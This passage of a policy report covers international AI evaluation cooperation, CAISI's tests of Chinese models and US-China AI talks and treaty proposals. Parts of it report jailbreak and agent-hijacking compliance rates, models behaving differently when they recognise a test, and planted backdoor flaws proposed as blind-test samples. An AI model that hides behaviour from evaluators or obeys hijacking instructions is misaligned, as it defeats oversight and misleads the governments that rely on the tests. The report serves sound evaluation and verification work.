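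The American account of the same agreement is more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This wording may not worry the other nine members much, but it would make it harder to present the Network's methods to China as neutral science.

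The July 2026 guide turned some of the agreed points into detailed advice. It is for outside testers, such as companies, and covers automated tests of what models can do. It does not cover tests of safeguards or agents, expert assessments, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or how to interpret results. These omissions include much of what a government would want to know before relying on a foreign test. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

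No member of the Network has publicly agreed to accept another member's results in place of its own. The statement and the guide would make results easier to compare, but neither commits anyone to use those results. When Britain and Canada, which are close allies, renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, they agreed only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities" and to work on compatible standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise that the Network had published after July 2025.

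### When one country tests a rival's models

CAISI's first big report on China's open-weight models, in September 2025, compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports these results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
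- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Anyone with the weights and the same prompts could check the jailbreak figure. The figure on political content is harder to use abroad because it depends on who decides what is misleading. "Four times as many" also doesn't give the underlying rate. The announcement quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A reader in a third country could fairly wonder whether CAISI would have published the opposite result.

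Later reports are more persuasive. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

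CAISI took several precautions in that test. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public questions. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to show it was running the model properly. It also reported a result that favoured DeepSeek, whose model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

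The main Chinese figures are rival measurements of ability and don't address CAISI's findings on security or political content. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%. Gaps of 3% and eight months could both be right, because the result depends so much on the choice of test. In CAISI's own results, V4 Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on one maths competition and 34 points behind on a private programming test.

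A sceptic would challenge the private test. Keeping its questions secret stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions happen to suit American models.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

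In July 2026 the British institute joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write hacking tools. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. A higher score means a greater ability to do damage, so the comparison isn't simply favorable to American models. Britain's participation makes the result more credible, but participation by a country that doesn't depend on Washington for access to American models would add more credibility.

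Countries can more easily accept one another's findings that a model is dangerous than findings that it is safe. If CAISI shows that a model can break into a network, another country can study the record and run the attack again. If CAISI finds that the model can't, the testers may not have tried hard enough, so a foreign government would have to judge their skill and effort.

### When a model recognises the test

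Honest laboratories with identical methods can still agree on a wrong answer, because a model may behave differently when something suggests it is being tested. Suppose a model would leak private data in 5% of real conversations but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Every laboratory would measure a leak rate of about 1%. Getting the same result from a second laboratory would make people more confident in that figure, but it would still be too low.

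A test can also make an agent look less safe than it is. In the Network's exercise of July 2025, one agent agreed to create a false identity and use it to apply for an American social security number, but it described the task as an exercise and advised responsible use. It might have refused a request it thought was real. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other in English alone. In 2026, Baek and colleagues again saw agents show awareness of a simulation, even though the researchers had disguised file paths and web addresses that might give the test away.

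Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed it is being tested. But the Network warned in its July 2026 guide that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that no established way yet exists to measure how often this happens. It advises testers to report any signs they find and discuss how these might affect the results.

More realistic tests should help, but they can be dangerous. The British institute's accident in July 2026 happened during a test that gave agents access to the live internet. Singapore and South Korea instead built local copies of most of the services their agents used. Governments could also compare test results with records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but the developer holds most of those records and would have to protect its customers' privacy.

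### How to make a result usable abroad

A government that wants others to use its results should start by publishing its methods, including the exact model version, the prompts, the number of attempts and the grading rules. A summary isn't enough. In the November 2024 exercise, the three teams had to read one another's code and records to find out why their maths scores differed. Some details have to stay private. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking.

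Countries could share secret test questions in confidence. Each side could write half of them, so that neither could fill the test with the questions that made its rival look worst. Before testing began, each would publish a digital fingerprint of its half, which is a short code computed from the file. Almost any change to the file changes the code, so after the test the other side could see the questions and confirm that nobody had swapped them. Both would then have to write new questions, because a developer might train on the old ones. NIST is launching a closed-off test environment for researchers, which suggests that at least part of the equipment for such an arrangement will exist.

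Laboratories could also take blind tests, extending a method that Vij and colleagues recommend for making human grading more reliable. An organiser would make several versions of an open model, some with a planted flaw, such as revealing a password in response to a certain phrase. Each laboratory would test every version without knowing which were flawed. A laboratory that misses one flaw in five would have only about a 4% chance of catching all 14 flawed versions in a test (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). Results on the versions without flaws would show which laboratories raise false alarms.

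These samples would show whether a laboratory can find flaws that someone thought to plant, which may be easier to find than natural ones. A laboratory might also try harder if it recognised a sample, so the organiser should mix the samples with ordinary work.

A second country should also repeat some of the tests. Rerunning the first country's code takes little work and would reveal invented or accidental results. Building a separate set-up, as Singapore and South Korea did, takes more work but shows whether the finding depends on how one team built its test. Either is easy if the model's weights are open. For closed models, the second country needs to be given access, which the US government withheld from Britain for a time in 2026.

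Governments could then decide in advance how much disagreement to tolerate. Suppose they agree to restrict any model that completes more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and their laboratories' scores have usually been within 10 points of each other in past comparisons. They could accept a foreign score of 25% or 80%, but would need to retest a model that scored 45%. If their scores differed by as much as the 23 points between Singapore and South Korea, they would have to retest any model that scored between about 27% and 73%. Closer agreement on methods would therefore reduce the number of tests that each country had to repeat.

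## How far can the United States and China go without trusting each other's oversight?

The United States and China are a long way from accepting each other's AI test results. Since 2024 their governments have promised to talk about AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on any inspections.

### What the two governments have agreed

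| Meeting | What they agreed | Did both publish it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Each gave its own summary | There was no commitment to check |
| Lima, November 2024 | People will decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a government dialogue on AI | China did, and the US treasury secretary spoke of a "protocol" on television | Yes, since the dialogue met in September |
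| Washington, September 2026 | To hold another round and set up a channel for AI incidents | Yes, in slightly different words | Partly, when an incident becomes public some other way |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions | No, China's summary was more general | No |

At the Geneva talks, the US team consisted of technical experts, while China's included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Chinese officials seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. Afterwards the Americans complained about China's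 misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Six months after Geneva, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country would let the other examine the software in its nuclear command system, so neither can check whether the other is keeping the promise. But they have little reason to cheat, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The promise is also limited, because a president could keep it while relying on an AI system's warning of an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to find red lines that both can accept.

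*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry discussed the planned AI dialogue at a briefing on 19 May 2026. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had already spoken of a safety protocol in a television interview during the Beijing summit. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that he thought the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead".

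The first round took place in September, during trade negotiations. A few days later, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced the incident channel. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" in a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council promised one "in November 2026" in an "AI" dialogue.

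The negotiators ran short of time and left the practical details for later, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuantantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article listed what they still had to settle, including which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if a country failed to report. By mid-November, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

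After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the new military promise in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that chose its own target could break the first version without breaking the second. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), refers to keeping AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the promise will work.

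It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. In the accompanying essay, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

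Critics think these meetings have achieved little. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said that Trump had thrown Xi a party instead of dealing with AI safety, and warned that people might remember the summit as a fatal blunder. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had already called the results of the Geneva talks modest. Before the September round, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to agree at most on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

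Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful, arguing in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that regular contact between officials could make relations more durable than the presidents' friendship alone could make them. The critics are right that none of the published commitments requires a company in either country to test a model differently. Wang's argument depends on whether officials use the new channel, and they have had little time to do so.

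### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks strong, binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer to protect its own people, whatever the other country does. Officials and researchers from both countries would still meet to share ways to detect and reduce dangers, and to learn how seriously the other side takes them.

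Sheehan considers trust between the two governments unrealistic and unnecessary. The Americans can't just take Chinese officials at their word when they claim to take a risk "very seriously". But in a long discussion, experts can often tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about a problem and tried to build a safeguard. That judgment, combined with an analysis of the other country's interests, helps predict what it might do. Such discussions are better evidence of rigour than of independence, though, since a skilled tester may work for a minister who ignores the results.

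The main objection is that a country may neglect safety if being careful would lose it its lead. If a thorough test delays a model by two weeks, a country that is eight months ahead gives up about 6% of its lead, but a country one month ahead gives up nearly half. Self-interest is therefore least likely to produce caution when the race is close. Bessent's remark about being in the lead also suggests that American interest in the talks could fade as Chinese models catch up.

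Supporters of the parallel approach have some good replies. Precautions against the theft of model weights help a country keep its lead. Sheehan adds that China introduced mandatory registration and testing without dramatically slowing its AI industry. He also expects each side to assume the worst if it knows nothing about the other's safeguards. If he is right, even mildly encouraging news could make a difference, provided it was accurate. In the earlier game-theory example, a government that put the chance of its rival's restraint at 63% needed to raise that estimate by only four percentage points before restraint became its own best choice.

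A government might decide to race faster if it learned that its rival had no serious safeguards. Sheehan accepts that the parallel approach may not be enough. It suits safety measures that a country would want to take alone, but it can't produce a long pause if each government would pause only when the other did.

Sheehan also opposes using the dialogue to bargain, for example by trading more Chinese safety work for looser American chip controls. He doubts that a country would do difficult safety work well if it saw the work as a concession. The dispute over Chinese audits is a partial counterexample, because China gave way under pressure and American inspectors still got real access. But the inspectors could see whether the files were complete, and half-hearted safety research is harder to detect.

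Separating the AI talks from trade may be difficult. China's commerce ministry described the September round as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, who speaks for Washington on the AI dialogue, also deals with tariffs and chip restrictions.

### Warning each other in time

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, wants the two governments to designate emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. Xiao also proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to discuss testing, incident reports and the release of new models. To reduce cyberattacks, the two countries could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable uses of AI.

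Xiao's main fear is that one government will mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company damages an American power network, and officials in Washington think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose China would promptly report 80% of accidents and would falsely report an accident after 40% of attacks. A report from China would then raise the probability of an accident from 50% to 67%, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67. Silence would lower it to 25%, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

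Once a warning channel exists, failing to use it can make an accident look more like an attack, though China's regulator might be silent only because it had not noticed the problem yet. A warning would be more convincing if it came with evidence that an attacker would rarely hand over, such as the agent's full logs. If China would supply logs after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, receiving them would raise the chance of an accident from 50% to 89%.

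Contact points could still go unused in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A leader may refuse a call because answering seems weak, or because nobody has decided what to say.

The two governments could reduce this danger by letting technical staff use the channel for routine business, so that sending an alert needs no political decision. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it promised to keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. American and Chinese officials could similarly exchange monthly test messages and reports of minor software flaws. A government could still order its staff to stay silent, but the other side would notice the silence more easily.

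Companies and universities hold much of the knowledge that officials would need in an emergency, while governments have the authority to act. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap". A contact point would therefore need a fast link to the developers in its own country, or its staff might learn of an incident from the foreign government they were supposed to warn.

Each government could compare the warnings it received with incidents that researchers or journalists uncovered. If ten incidents at Chinese companies became public in a year and China had already reported seven of them, the United States might estimate that China reports 70% of its incidents. That estimate would probably be too high, because a government has the most reason to report incidents that will become public anyway.

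Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the presidents still met. Such restrictions may do more harm to meetings between engineers, who need to speak freely about their work. Xiao suggests holding those meetings online or in third countries, because researchers worry that taking part could complicate their later travel or exchanges.

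### What experts can safely share

Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could improve both countries' tests, but it could also help a rival build more dangerous models.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues study which kinds of safety research rivals could share. They say joint work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help one country catch up, reveal secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. They think verification research and shared safety protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

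Two institutes could agree, with little risk, on how to describe an incident or report the uncertainty in a score, since neither requires revealing how a model works. But a detailed set of questions about making a pathogen could guide someone who wanted to make one, and a method for drawing out a model's full hacking ability could help an attacker as much as a tester. Institutes could withhold such material and discuss only the kinds of ability they test for.

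Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that improve a model's safety much more than its abilities, such as one that makes it 25% safer and 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, but the risk depends on what the extra 2% consists of. Slightly better writing would only help a rival a little, whereas a slightly better ability to design pathogens would endanger everyone. If sharing a technique directly looks too risky, Sheehan suggests that experts discuss broader approaches instead.

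People who think talks help the rival can point to the risk that China might learn about American weaknesses or use the dialogue to press for better chips. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials reply that Washington would gain too, because the talks would offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable argument for Americans, but it gives China a reason to keep its best engineers away. The two sides could avoid this problem by starting with shared protocols or research on open models, where neither would have to discuss its most advanced work.

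### Slowing down together

Some people, including the AI company employees who appealed to the US government in July 2026, want countries to be able to slow AI development together. The engineering firm Amodo argues that the United States and China would need verification to do this. Without it, each government would have to rely on the other's regulator to notice and stop a company that sped up again.

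The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, published an especially demanding plan in November 2025. Its draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

- No one could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act.
- Inspectors would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.
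- Owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities.
- Members would ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

The limit of 16 chips is low because even a small hidden cluster could break the training limit if it ran long enough. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, compared with about a month for 1,000 chips.

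The treaty would let people keep using existing AI systems that its drafters consider safe. But it would affect many universities and small companies as well as the leading developers. Better algorithms could also make the training limit too high, which is one reason for the proposed restrictions on research.

Any plan that begins with verification faces the objection that the technology may not be ready in time. MIRI's plan relies heavily on counting chips and gathering them where inspectors can watch them, so it doesn't need every new device to work. Governments could also build verification tools while still disagreeing about a treaty.

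Foreigners will find it harder to count China's chips as it makes more of its own, because American export records will cover less of its computing power. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

The other objection is that verification would expose secrets. Inspectors can count chips without reading a company's code, but they would have to learn much more to enforce a ban on research. They might need to interview scientists and judge whether an experiment had a dangerous purpose. The treaty could leave out the research ban to protect secrets, but developers could then keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

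The authors acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Verification can't persuade a government that would rather race and expects to win, because it can only reassure governments that already prefer joint restraint.

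### How much each measure relies on the other regulator

The five steps of the ladder of cooperation run from exchanging information (step 1) to binding mutual limits (step 5).

| Measure | Step | Reliance on the other country's regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel | 1 | Almost none, since each country acts for its own reasons |
| Exchange of testing methods | 1 | Little, since experts can try a method themselves |
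| Incident channel and contact points | 2 | A lot when no warning comes |
| Joint technical group | 1, or 3 if it tests models | Little, if both sides see the raw results |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | 5 | None on an AI regulator, but a lot on the other's leaders and armed forces |
| Draft treaty | 5 | Little for chips that inspectors can count, but more for banned research |

None of these measures involves step 4, where one country would skip its own tests because the other had already done them. The two governments could limit computing without that step. Inspectors would need access to chips, but neither country would have to accept the other's judgement that a model is safe.

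The incident channel relies on a foreign regulator more than its modest aims suggest, because the regulator can hide an incident by not reporting it. Direct checks on chips would be much harder to negotiate but would depend less on the regulator's honesty.
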